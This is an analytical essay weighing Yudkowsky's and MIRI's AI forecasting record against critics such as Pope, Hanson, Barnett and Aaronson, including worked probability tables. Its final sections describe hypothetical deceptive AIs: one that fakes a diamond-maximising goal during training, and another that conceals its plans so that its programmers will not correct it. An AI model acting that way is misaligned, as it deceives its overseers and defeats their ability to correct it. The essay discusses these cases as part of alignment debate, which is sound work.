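so one that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict, then takes whichever action has the highest expected reward according to those that remain. It would need an infinitely powerful computer. Given one, Yudkowsky said, the equation already contains everything that people imagine to be hard about intelligence.

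Neither GPT-4 nor any other real machine could refute that or do much to confirm it, because the equation doesn't cover what can be done with a limited number of chips. Patel compared the theory to a nineteenth-century scientist pointing at the sun when asked how powerful a fusion bomb would be. Yudkowsky conceded that the course of AI progress was "a bunch of details" that do not easily follow from the general theory.

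Some of those details matter for danger. AIXI's reward is specified from outside, whereas a trained network gets its goals, if it has any, from a training process that nobody fully understands. The case for danger needs a claim about that process, which, unlike a definition of intelligence, could be factually wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks the method matters. He told Patel that he would have been much more worried in 2001 if he had seen deep learning coming. But if a surprise about method can make the outlook worse, he can't use the Wright Flyer to rule out a surprise that makes it better, so he has to argue that deep learning was bad news. His reason is that networks are opaque, and critics answer that these particular networks learned from human writing. When Patel raised this point, Yudkowsky granted that training on human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but said the chance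 would still be roughly zero.

### The rocket

On Bankless, Yudkowsky argued that when people are wrong about a first rocket, it rarely flies better than they expected, and that his own mistakes therefore gave him no hope.

Pope thought that this got the roles backwards. The engineer says that the rocket will work, so finding a mistake in the engineer's reasoning makes it less likely to fly. Yudkowsky is the outside commentator who lists reasons why the rocket is doomed, and its chances should go up if one of them is wrong. A person whose evidence mostly points towards disaster should expect to become more hopeful, on average, when some of that evidence fails. Pope could think of only one exception, in which Yudkowsky might have put the odds of survival at one in a million before looking at any evidence, then raised them to one in 10,000 because of encouraging evidence. Losing some of that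 evidence would make things look worse, but nothing else Yudkowsky says about AI sounds like this.

One reader of Pope's post agreed that the comparison was bad, because someone judging a project in advance can easily foresee a problem but miss its solution. A person who realised that re-entry would burn up a spacecraft, but never thought of heat-resistant tiles, would be too pessimistic. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was making the narrower point that people seldom solve a technical problem by accident. Inventors, for example, took decades to arrive at tungsten for light bulb filaments.

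The narrower reading of the rocket analogy is the better argument, but it assumes that safe AI designs are rare, which the lottery analogy was also supposed to show. A random correction to someone's beliefs will seldom lead to a safe design if such designs are rare, but it often might if they are fairly common. The rocket analogy therefore gives no separate support to someone who doubts the lottery analogy.

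There is also at least one recorded case of the kind of error that the comparison makes sound unlikely. While arguing that Christiano's complicated alignment plans would not work on the first try, Yudkowsky wrote that in a world where they did, GANs would have worked on the first try too. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are a way of training AI to produce images.) He assumed they had not. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they had, with less than a day's work. This is a single example, and it concerns making AI capable rather than safe, but Yudkowsky himself chose it as a sign of how easily new ideas in AI work.

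### Scoring the debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky has said that Gwern won the old debate with Hanson, from a more extreme position than Yudkowsky's own. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked this sort of claim against about 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013. For each prediction, it considered whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by the years that followed. Five of these judgments seemed fairly clear.

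| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, in the reviewer's view | An objection from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, with its hand-typed facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | A reader who expects language models to fail calls it for Hanson |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little | The same reader calls it a draw |
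| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson | Developers mostly train new systems from scratch |
| Can one AI's improvements easily pass to others? | No | Yes | Hanson | The reviewer may have misread Yudkowsky's claim |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson | The right algorithms might have gone far on 2008 hardware |

The last row is the most damaging to Yudkowsky. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its makers ran on graphics chips so they could make it much larger. By the reviewer's figure, the computing power used for training doubled every six months for the next eight years, which is sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,000.

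One reader asked what would have happened if someone had sent either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008. This reader thought the papers alone would have let people get far quite quickly, because people had no use for so much hardware until they had algorithms that could exploit it. That may be true, though nobody can test it. But Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop would be enough for a human-level mind. Others noted in his favour that by 2023 a small language model could run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that such models were much dumber than the large ones and couldn't go on learning, so they hardly supported his guess.

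Yudkowsky has a stronger complaint about the row on sharing knowledge. Developers can average the weights of two networks and sometimes get a working network with the skills of both. Readers who knew this research agreed that the networks generally need a common starting point and some shared early training. Yudkowsky's example in the debate involved two AIs that had formed their ideas separately, and sharing between such AIs is still awkward. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge. Each was therefore right about part of the question, although Hanson got the one point.

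The choice of questions also matters, because none of the five clear calls covers what Yudkowsky considers the main dispute. He told Patel that the real quarrel was over whether single AI systems would do many different things, as he expected, or whether there would be many systems each doing something different. GPT-3 writes, translates and does arithmetic, which fits his side much better. Gwern went further than Yudkowsky on this question, since he expected even more from one simple, general design, but he was much nearer to Hanson on computing power.

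The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but said other readers could reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Several readers disagreed in Yudkowsky's favor. One of his defenders was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. Another reader criticized both men, arguing that if people still disagree about how a prediction turned out when its time is up, it may have been closer to astrology than forecasting.

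Hanson's three wins all make it harder for one small project to race ahead of the world in secret. They are therefore evidence against the old picture of a program in a basement that takes over in a week, but much weaker evidence against a danger from large companies with enormous computers. Readers disagreed about Hanson's own view of the danger, but one who had followed his later remarks recalled him putting the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%.

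### What MIRI has said since

Yudkowsky's account of his record became humbler between 2021 and 2023. In his written exchange with Christiano, he claimed that events had borne out his views better than Hanson's. When Patel asked him in March 2023 whether he had foreseen that deep learning would become the main approach to AI, he answered "No." He still thought he had done better than Hanson on generality, but he disliked presenting himself as right about anything "when I feel I've been wrong about so much".

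He also gave Patel a more detailed history of his timelines than before. From 2015 to 2017, AI repeatedly moved faster than he expected, and he began to fear that there was very little time. Then in 2019 and 2020, he said, things slowed down a bit. He offered this as an example of healthy reasoning, in which estimates go down as well as up. The years are an odd choice, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. If he thought at the time that AI was slowing down, he was judging its speed by something other than language models.

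One MIRI employee, who stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky, wrote that Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic all along about how people would build AGI. That is true of dates and many particular designs, but Yudkowsky was once confident that algorithms would matter more than hardware. His own account is more candid than his colleague's, since he told Patel that he used to expect a mind made of several specialised systems.

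In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It repeats the defence Yudkowsky gave in 2023, that the date and route of powerful AI are hard to predict but the outcome is easy. They argued that AI is dangerous because companies grow networks by gradient descent instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody decides what the finished machine will want. MIRI had once hoped to replace this method. In 2018, Soares gave the opacity of deep learning as his reason for looking for another way to build AI. By 2025, he and Yudkowsky were no longer offering another way, and that opacity had become a main part of their case for stopping development.

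## The view that the errors weaken MIRI's case for danger

Yudkowsky's defenders separate his mistakes about how people would build AI from his reasons for fearing it. His critics think both came from the same idea of what intelligence is. They argue that if this idea led him to expect the wrong kind of machine, he should be less sure of what he infers from it about the machine's goals.

Critics were citing Yudkowsky's track record against him before GPT-4 came out. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, his older beliefs had turned out wrong, and those that events had not yet settled looked overconfident in hindsight. Its author had often encountered the claim that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, and decided to dispute it publicly after Yudkowsky published a post saying that everyone was virtually certain to die soon.

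A bad record matters most to people who rely on Yudkowsky's word because they can't check his reasoning. Those who can check it need to know whether it depends on the beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope explained this reasoning in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, his 2023 reply to the Bankless interview. Pope works on alignment and put the chance of doom at around 5%. In his view, powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complicated data. The transformer's inventors designed it for language, yet with almost no changes it also learned to recognise images, process sound and play games. Yudkowsky had expected an AI's abilities to come mostly from its design, and this disagreement affects what goals each of them expects an AI to have.

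On Bankless, Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. He argued that if training picks a point in the sphere more or less at random, the result will almost certainly be alien. Pope answered that developers can reach only a very small part of the sphere. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. He also argued that few learning processes work well, and that the best ones resemble the brain's in using a lot of prediction and a little reward. Because most of the training data is human writing, he expected the results to be more human still.

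Pope's argument is a good reply to the lottery comparison, which assumes that every goal in a vast range is equally likely. It is weaker as evidence that the reachable minds are friendly. Forty yes-or-no choices still allow 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. The classifier's makers were also training it towards one known set of labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a general AI would do when its makers were not there to correct it.

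Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, in which evolution selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who love ice cream. Evolution changes the genome, he argued, which sets up the brain's learning process, and each generation learns its habits and values afresh. Gradient descent acts directly on what a network has learned. People who grow up with ice cream come to want it because they eat it and find it rewarding, which Pope compared to training a fresh copy of a system on new data. Yudkowsky's worry is about a single trained system that behaves differently in a new situation, so on Pope's account people's taste for ice cream is not an example of it.

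Pope concluded that, in practice, developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is hard, because the program that assigns rewards is often itself a trained network, and nobody knows exactly what it will reward. If Pope is right about evolution, Yudkowsky loses the only real example he gave Patel of a training process that missed its target. But this objection would be just as strong if Yudkowsky had been right about scaling and had predicted GPT-4 perfectly.

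They also disagreed about what GPT models want. Yudkowsky offered what he called a wild guess, that a network trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny imitation humans that were easier to predict. Pope thinks these models predict text without having prediction as a goal, much as water runs downhill but never digs out a lake bed to get lower. He added that evolution shaped people to predict what they will see next, yet nobody longs to sit in a dark room where prediction is easy. After readers objected, he conceded that he had overstated the point about people, since some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable things are.

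### Cynics, rockets and security

Pope linked the case for danger to the failure to foresee scaling most directly when he discussed Yudkowsky's opinion of optimists. Yudkowsky had said that optimists were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understood why things are hard. Pope thought this was patronising and wrong, because the grizzled old cynics of machine learning had expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They had good theoretical reasons and changed their minds only after the networks worked. Pope put Yudkowsky in the same camp because Yudkowsky had once scorned people who expected a network to think.

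Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of learning, gave a similar account in a comment on an essay by Scott Aaronson. He and his colleagues had thought they understood the subject reasonably well, and their theory suggested that no method could make such progress in the foreseeable future. He concluded that they had greatly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

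The cynics may still be right about most new ideas, even though they were wrong about one very important method. Pope listed eleven ambitious ways of improving AI that researchers had tried, such as letting networks edit their own weights, and said that most did not work very well. He argued from this that no easy trick will suddenly make AI far more capable. The list also suggests that someone who doubts a new machine learning idea will usually be right, which is roughly what Yudkowsky says about alignment proposals.

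Pope's remark about calibration is more convincing. When Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that GANs had not worked on the first try, he was using the difficulty of ordinary machine learning to judge the difficulty of alignment. Pope agreed that the two are related, but he thought someone who misjudges the difficulty of ordinary machine learning should not expect to have better intuitions about alignment, where there are far fewer results to learn from.

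He also thought Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets and computer security were misleading. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network and lose little performance. They can train one copy of a model on each of two tasks, add together the changes in the weights, and get a model that does both. Doubling a network's size usually does no harm, while doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks can make the rocket explode. In security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope said nobody hunts for flaws this way while developers are giving an AI its values, so a method that worked 99% of the time would be close to a solution. He suggested that developers could train several AIs and have them check one another.

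The strength of this last suggestion depends on why the method fails. If each of three training runs has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all three do is

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If a single flaw in the method spoils every run, the chance stays at about 1%. Yudkowsky thinks current methods have a flaw of this shared kind, so he would not expect extra runs to help much.

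### Yudkowsky's reply, and a stronger version of the charge

Yudkowsky's own reply addressed only his statement on Bankless that current AI does not get smarter as you run it. Pope took this to be about training, during which networks do get smarter. Yudkowsky wrote that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him, because he meant that a finished GPT-4 learns nothing from being used. Pope added the correction to his post but kept his conclusion. He said developers choose to separate learning from use, and DeepMind could have programmed AlphaGo Zero to update its weights during a game. Researchers who build systems that learn continuously have not found them massively more efficient with data. Pope therefore did not expect this one improvement to make AI much more capable.

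Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed a critic who had made the effort to engage with his arguments. Another replied that Yudkowsky had answered critics at length many times and did not have to answer everyone. Yudkowsky's correction was fair, but it did not address Pope's objections about evolution and the range of possible minds.

One reader of the post connected the old mistake to the case for danger more closely than Pope had. In 2008 Yudkowsky told people not to expect a network to think just because it resembled a brain. In a later debate with the writer Scott Alexander about whether an AI could learn "don't steal" or would learn only "don't get caught", he said that no amount of gradient descent, even on 100 quadrillion neurons, would produce an AI that looked like an evolved human with a childhood. The reader thought Yudkowsky reasoned the same way both times, refusing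 to expect a human property in something that was not human. In 2008 the property was intelligence, and networks turned out to be capable of a good deal of it.

Another reader objected that Yudkowsky could have believed networks would work and still thought their enthusiasts had bad reasons. The critic accepted part of the objection and edited the comment to label its readings of Yudkowsky as interpretations.

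The critic's main point doesn't depend on how anyone reads the old essay. "Nothing you do with gradient descent will produce this" is a much stronger claim than "this resemblance proves nothing" and needs far more support. To defend it, Yudkowsky needs to explain which features of human evolution are indispensable and why. In the debate he mentioned the small amount of information in the genome and the way evolution searches. The critic replied that Yudkowsky had not shown why either was necessary for learning not to steal, and this seems right.

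### What Yudkowsky conceded to Fridman

People argued over Yudkowsky's words to Fridman under a 2023 forum post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which argues that people should stop hoping for a more transparent kind of AI. According to the post, every known intelligent system, animal or machine, consists of many simple units connected together, and networks overtook the other designs that programmers had spent years on. Systems that run on matrix arithmetic are the easiest of these to study, since living neurons fire at irregular times and are hard to measure. Any program that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, because people write about everything.

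A commenter who identified as a "connectivist" replied that this had been obvious for a while, and accused Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong of "groupthink" against neural networks. The commenter said the defence that they had only thought other methods would be safer "doesn't really help much if no other paradigms ever had a chance."

A different commenter made the claim Gwern challenged, saying Yudkowsky had admitted to Fridman that he had thought neural networks wouldn't work. This commenter felt comfortable saying so because Yudkowsky himself had presented his belief as a wrong prediction.

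Yudkowsky's words support Gwern's reading. He was talking about one design and one way of improving it, and he could doubt how far that would go without thinking that the design didn't work. Gwern's paraphrase is a little broad, because Yudkowsky mentioned only transformers and not deep learning as a whole. But the other commenter was right that Yudkowsky conceded an error, since Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong and he said yes.

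Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" is better evidence for the critics. He listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, one of which was to run the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers. He said that two of the five, copying a human brain exactly and evolving an AI by natural selection, would work given enough resources. He did not rule out the other three, but he was clearly sceptical of them.

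Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a flying machine, which is hard for someone who knows only that birds somehow fly and has no concept of lift. One reader answered that the Montgolfier brothers built balloons that flew, even though they thought smoke lifted the balloons when it was really the hot air. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that gradient descent does most of the building in modern AI and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power because it works without understanding. On that reading, he was right that building without understanding is inefficient.

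He had already accepted that a blind search could produce intelligence, since he granted that evolution would work. He may have underestimated how much less computation gradient descent would need than evolution. That is a large error about method, but it does not change his reason for distrusting blind searches. In the same essay, someone praised neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood. He replied that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad," but he did not deny that the networks solved problems.

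If networks were always the only practical route, MIRI's search for safer foundations was unlikely to succeed however well it was done. This is a serious criticism of MIRI's judgement, but it doesn't make networks safer. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* acknowledges that the lack of an alternative could be very bad news for anyone who expects AGI soon and doubts that researchers will learn to understand networks in time. It is more hopeful itself, and mentions experiments in which researchers made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and steered a maze-solving program towards new goals.

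### Patel's challenge

Patel told Yudkowsky that other people had foreseen that language models would scale, while Yudkowsky had not. He asked what track record should convince the rest of the world that Yudkowsky's conclusions were right. He added that the head of the leading AI company had credited Yudkowsky with doing the most to accelerate AI, presumably the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

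Yudkowsky treated his effect on the AI race as separate from his ability to predict AI. He said it would be a real scientific success if someone had written down in advance which capabilities would appear as the models grew, not only that their loss would fall. If that person then used the same theory to predict something about alignment, they could have "an interesting fight". He knew of nobody who had predicted the capabilities in this way.

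This is a reasonable test for a scientific theory, and it reduces the credit due to people who merely expected bigger models to be better. But Yudkowsky fails it too. When Patel asked why anyone should trust him, he mainly argued that nobody else deserved much trust either. If nobody can predict what the next model will do, a very confident forecast about a much later one needs some other support. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the argument that nearly all possible goals are bad for humans, an argument Pope attacked.

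He also said that many of his successful predictions began with someone announcing a theory on which some development was 30 years away. He would say that they couldn't know that, and the development would happen sooner. Patel thought this earned him credit as a calm, agnostic forecaster, but said that to predict something as extreme as human extinction, he needed to show that his own theory gave him much greater foresight.

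Patel found it odd that the success of deep learning and language models had not changed Yudkowsky's basic picture. Yudkowsky said that it had, and his views had changed a good deal, mostly towards pessimism. Fifteen or twenty years earlier, he had hoped to give the first powerful AI the goal of working out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, a plan he now called stupid even for its time.

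Patel pointed out that someone who is 99% sure of doom has little room to become more pessimistic. The figure rises only to about 99.5% if the problem looks twice as hard, but falls to about 98% if it looks twice as easy. Yudkowsky agreed, but said few of the surprises of the past 20 years had made the problem look easier. The best news he could name was that AI had become visibly alarming to ordinary people, which might lead to better policy.

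A long run of bad news is not in itself a sign of bias. Using Patel's figures, suppose bad news has probability p and moves the estimate up by half a point, while good news moves it down by a whole point. A person whose beliefs are in order should expect the changes to balance:

p × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 1, which gives p = 2/3.

Such a person would expect bad news twice as often as good news. But this works only if the person would recognise good news. Critics suspect that Yudkowsky would not, because he treats the success of networks trained on human writing as bad news, while they think it is partly good.

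Critics continued to complain after the interviews that Yudkowsky's theory cannot be tested. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this complaint about the book he wrote with Soares. They said they had expected evidence that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables and analogies. All three have an interest in the matter, since critics had told them that their own work would destroy the world.

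### Aaronson's defence of his own mistake

In a podcast he recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. Yudkowsky, who liked to contradict such statements, was incredulous, and Aaronson repeated it. When people mocked him for this on Twitter in 2023, Aaronson admitted in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken much faster progress more seriously.

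Aaronson then partly defended his younger self, first by noting that Yudkowsky had also failed to foresee that pure scaling would produce such advances. Yudkowsky seemed to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Nobody did, so Aaronson thought he had arguably been right to doubt that part of the story. He added that hardly anyone had predicted what happened after 2012, and that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict it.

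This justifies doubting the key, but it does much less to justify the estimate of thousands of years. Even if one argument that something will happen soon is bad, there may be other reasons to expect it. One commenter on the essay wrote that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones.

Aaronson criticized himself on the same point. He had believed he was being radically uncertain, but he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay as they were. This supports Yudkowsky's remark to Patel that ignorance about the future is no reason to expect it to look normal. Aaronson also did not conclude that AI was safe, and once he saw the evidence for rapid progress, he took a position at OpenAI to work on safety.

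He had also given a probability of about 2% for the classic disaster in which an AI with some trivial goal destroys humanity. He joked that he had reached it rigorously, by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might call sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

His figure was much higher for a catastrophe in which AI was one of several causes, alongside a war, for example. Critics can therefore cite his essay as an example of Yudkowsky's error excusing someone else's, but it gives them little reason to think the error means the danger is lower.

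### How much one failed belief should matter

An example with invented numbers shows what Yudkowsky's critics and defenders disagree about. Let H be the hypothesis that general intelligence has a core, and suppose someone is 90% sure of it before GPT-4. Suppose also that GPT-4's abilities are four times as likely if H is false. Afterwards, this person's belief in H should be

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 0.69.

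Belief in the core falls from 90% to 69%, a substantial change. The effect on the probability of disaster, D, depends on how dangerous AI would be in each case:

P(D) = P(H) · P(D | H) + P(not H) · P(D | not H).

The table gives the overall danger for different views of what happens if there is no core, assuming the danger is 95% if there is one.

| Danger if there is no core | Overall danger before GPT-4 | Overall danger after GPT-4 |
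|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| 99% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The surprise and the loss of confidence in the core are the same in all three rows. A critic who thinks that AI without a core would be fairly safe should become a good deal more hopeful. A defender who thinks it would be almost as dangerous can reasonably keep nearly the same estimate. The bottom row is closest to Yudkowsky's remark that he would have been more worried in 2001 if he had seen deep learning coming. Someone who thinks that opaque networks are worse than the AI he expected should consider disaster more likely now that the old picture has failed.

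The factor of four can also be disputed. Someone who thinks GPT-4 is a large collection of shallow skills could say that GPT-4 was about as likely whether or not there is a core, which would put the factor close to one. Someone who counts GPT-3 as a second surprise of equal size would lower belief in the core to 36%. That drop would be too large if both models succeeded for the same reason, because anyone who had learned from GPT-3 that scaling works should have been less surprised by GPT-4.

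Even large changes to the factor matter little in the middle row, where the overall danger cannot fall below 90%. The disagreement is mostly about the figure in the first column. Pope's arguments about evolution and the range of reachable minds, and Barnett's argument about GPT-4's understanding of human values, are reasons to set it low. Yudkowsky sets it high because developers still cannot see or choose a network's goals, and he would say the same whether or not intelligence has a core.

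## Whether GPT-4's grasp of human values counts against MIRI

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment look easier than MIRI used to think. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied in the comments that he had misunderstood their old arguments, and he said they had misread his post. Both complaints were partly justified.

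Much of the confusion comes from treating three different things as one. An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of. People have *specified* their values to a machine if they have a function that a program can use to rate how good any outcome is. An AI *cares* about those values if it chooses its actions to bring about good outcomes.

Write V(x) for how good people would judge an outcome x to be. Specifying human values means having a function U, available to a computer, with

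U(x) ≈ V(x).

Making a machine care means building it to pick the action with the highest expected U. An AI could understand V very well and still leave its makers without a usable U, because it might lie to them or refuse to answer. Its makers could also have an excellent U and not know how to get a powerful AI to pursue it.

Barnett thinks MIRI considered it hard to specify human values, in addition to the difficulty of making an AI care about them. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to solving the specification problem to the standard of an ordinary person's judgement. He does not claim that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values, and he later put a warning against that reading at the top of his post. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

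### The texts Barnett relies on

In the 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person asks a wish-granting machine to get her farther from the centre of the building, and the machine throws her out of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the person also wanted her to be alive and unburned, among many other things. He wrote that it would take a finite but long message to describe "all the judgments you would make". Barnett takes these to be judgements that an ordinary person can already make, so he thinks a machine that reproduces them is real progress.

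Soares began an early version of *The Value Learning Problem* by warning that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Barnett quotes the 2016 version, in which Soares wrote that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

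Barnett also quotes a 2017 talk by Soares about smarter-than-human AI. Soares used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In effect, the broom scores one point for a full cauldron and none for an empty one, with no penalty for the flood. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left out other things he cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's search for actions to what that process produces. This is Barnett's best quotation because Soares lists both specifying values and making the AI care about them as work still to be done.

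Another text is from Arbital, a website of explanations about alignment. Barnett assumes Yudkowsky wrote the page. Its author wished for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". The author thought such a function would probably solve the whole problem, but added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for one had been immediately rejected.

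A year after his post, Barnett restated his point without MIRI's vocabulary. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would pursue to the letter, with disastrous results wherever the goal differed from what the designers meant. Language models, however, usually do what their users mean.

### The burning building with GPT-4 as judge

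Suppose that the wish-granting machine can bring about any of three outcomes. The distances are invented.

| What happens to the mother | Distance from the building | Rank by distance | Rank by ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion throws her clear and kills her | 200 metres | 1 | 3 |
| A neighbour carries her out, badly burned | 60 metres | 2 | 2 |
| A firefighter carries her out unhurt | 30 metres | 3 | 1 |

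A machine that maximises distance picks the first outcome. GPT-4 easily picks the third when given the three descriptions and asked which one her child would want. So a programmer could replace the distance measure with a line of code that sends GPT-4 a description of each outcome and gets back a score. The programmer doesn't have to write down in advance that burns are bad, or think of everything else that could go wrong. This is roughly what Barnett means by a usable "human value function".

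The AI researcher Goertzel (2023) noticed the same ability. In *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, he wrote that GPT-4 was good at judging actions from a description of what someone did and why, and decent at guessing how people with different outlooks would judge them. He thought these models were far from AGI, and concluded that ethical reasoning was not one of the harder problems on the way there.

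Models do make mistakes in moral judgements. During an earlier argument about GPT-3, a sceptic tested Delphi, a model built to answer moral questions. It answered that a 90% chance of saving 500 lives was better than saving 400 for certain, and then gave the opposite answer. Another reader replied that this was bad logic, but that Delphi was "not saying 'kill all humans.'"

MIRI's defenders worry more about what happens when a powerful AI searches for whatever the judge rates highest. Say that GPT-4's score for an outcome is its true value plus an error of typical size s, and that the errors follow a bell curve. An AI that compares N equally good outcomes and takes the one with the highest score will pick one with an average error of roughly

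s · √(2 ln N),

or about 3.7s for a thousand outcomes and 6.4s for a billion. This grows slowly, and if errors were always so well behaved, a good judge could withstand a great deal of searching. But a superintelligence could also invent outcomes unlike anything in the judge's training data, or design them to look good in a description. Nothing keeps the errors small for those. The table doesn't test this, because a person wrote all three outcomes and described them honestly.

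### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about that. He thought the complexity of wishes mattered because a long, detailed goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it but are no reason to expect that anyone can.

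In the same reply he also admitted, "We did not expect GPT-4 to happen." He said this was why MIRI's people had not worded their old explanations to keep readers from misreading them once such a model existed. He guaranteed that if anyone had asked them at the time whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting human text, they would have said yes.

Barnett answered that he had said nothing about superintelligences failing to understand people, and suggested that Yudkowsky was replying to a stereotyped opponent. His complaint was largely fair. But Barnett admitted to another reader that he had added one of his clarifying paragraphs after people had replied. He said the version those people had read already explained that he meant more than passive understanding.

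One reader summarized the disagreement in terms of how much information it takes to describe human values. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks the description takes many bits, so an AI is unlikely to end up with human values by chance, while Barnett thinks the description is now very short, because a program can call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

Another participant objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while developers could build a language model into the system and consult it at every step. But it shows that a short description of a goal is not enough, since somebody still has to make the AI follow the advice.

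A more technical comment explained why short descriptions might not help even with that. Suppose that training favours simple goals, giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to pick out a weight of 2^(−ℓ), as AIXI does with programs. In a crude model, human values might take 1,000 bits to pick out, and a rival goal, such as getting high ratings, might take 990. In a much better model, the figures might fall to 30 and 20. Human values are now far easier to pick out, but the rival is still favoured by

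2^10 = 1,024 to 1,

just as before. The figures are invented, and real training also depends on which behaviour the developers reward. The commenter's point was that better understanding makes every goal easier to point to, bad ones included. Barnett needs a reason to think that it helps the good ones more.

Readers also argued about whether training can supply that reason. One of MIRI's defenders said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. On this view, an AI with flawed reasoning will get many things wrong, while an AI indifferent to people can be excellent at astrophysics. A critic answered that developers decide what training penalises, so if half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, training will penalise bad preferences just as it does bad predictions.

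The defender replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that its programmers want it to maximise diamonds. It maximises diamonds for as long as that serves its own goal, and during training its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an AI that really wants diamonds. The argument applies only to an AI that already has its own goal and knows enough about its situation to hide it. The critic thought training would shape the model's wants long before the model reached that point. GPT-4's answers to moral questions cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect them to be good.

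Yudkowsky did write that if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, this would be a small update in favour of success, because people might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of how such an AI thinks. But he called the rise of deep learning a huge update against success, because neural networks are so opaque. He also did not want to put a model's idea of human morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give an AI goals such as having little impact on the world. He said these goals were missing from the training data because humans do not have those values, but one reader pointed out that people do write about them.

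### Bensinger on the 2014 agenda

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time because he thought it would not persuade anyone if MIRI's people simply insisted that they had always believed something else. His best evidence was MIRI's first technical research agenda, from 2014, where MIRI explicitly said that poor language ability was not the problem. It wrote that even if a system is smart enough to work out the intended goals, its makers must also build it to pursue them. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, for example, and use contraceptives anyway.

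He made a similar point about a 2016 talk that Barnett had cited. In the talk, Yudkowsky described an AI that wants to produce smiles. It asks its programmers in plain English whether it may inject people with heroin, and they forbid it. Later it becomes smart enough to know that they would also object if it altered people's brains, so it behaves reassuringly and says nothing. This AI understands its programmers very well, but its goal was wrong from the start, and it hides its plans so that they won't change it.

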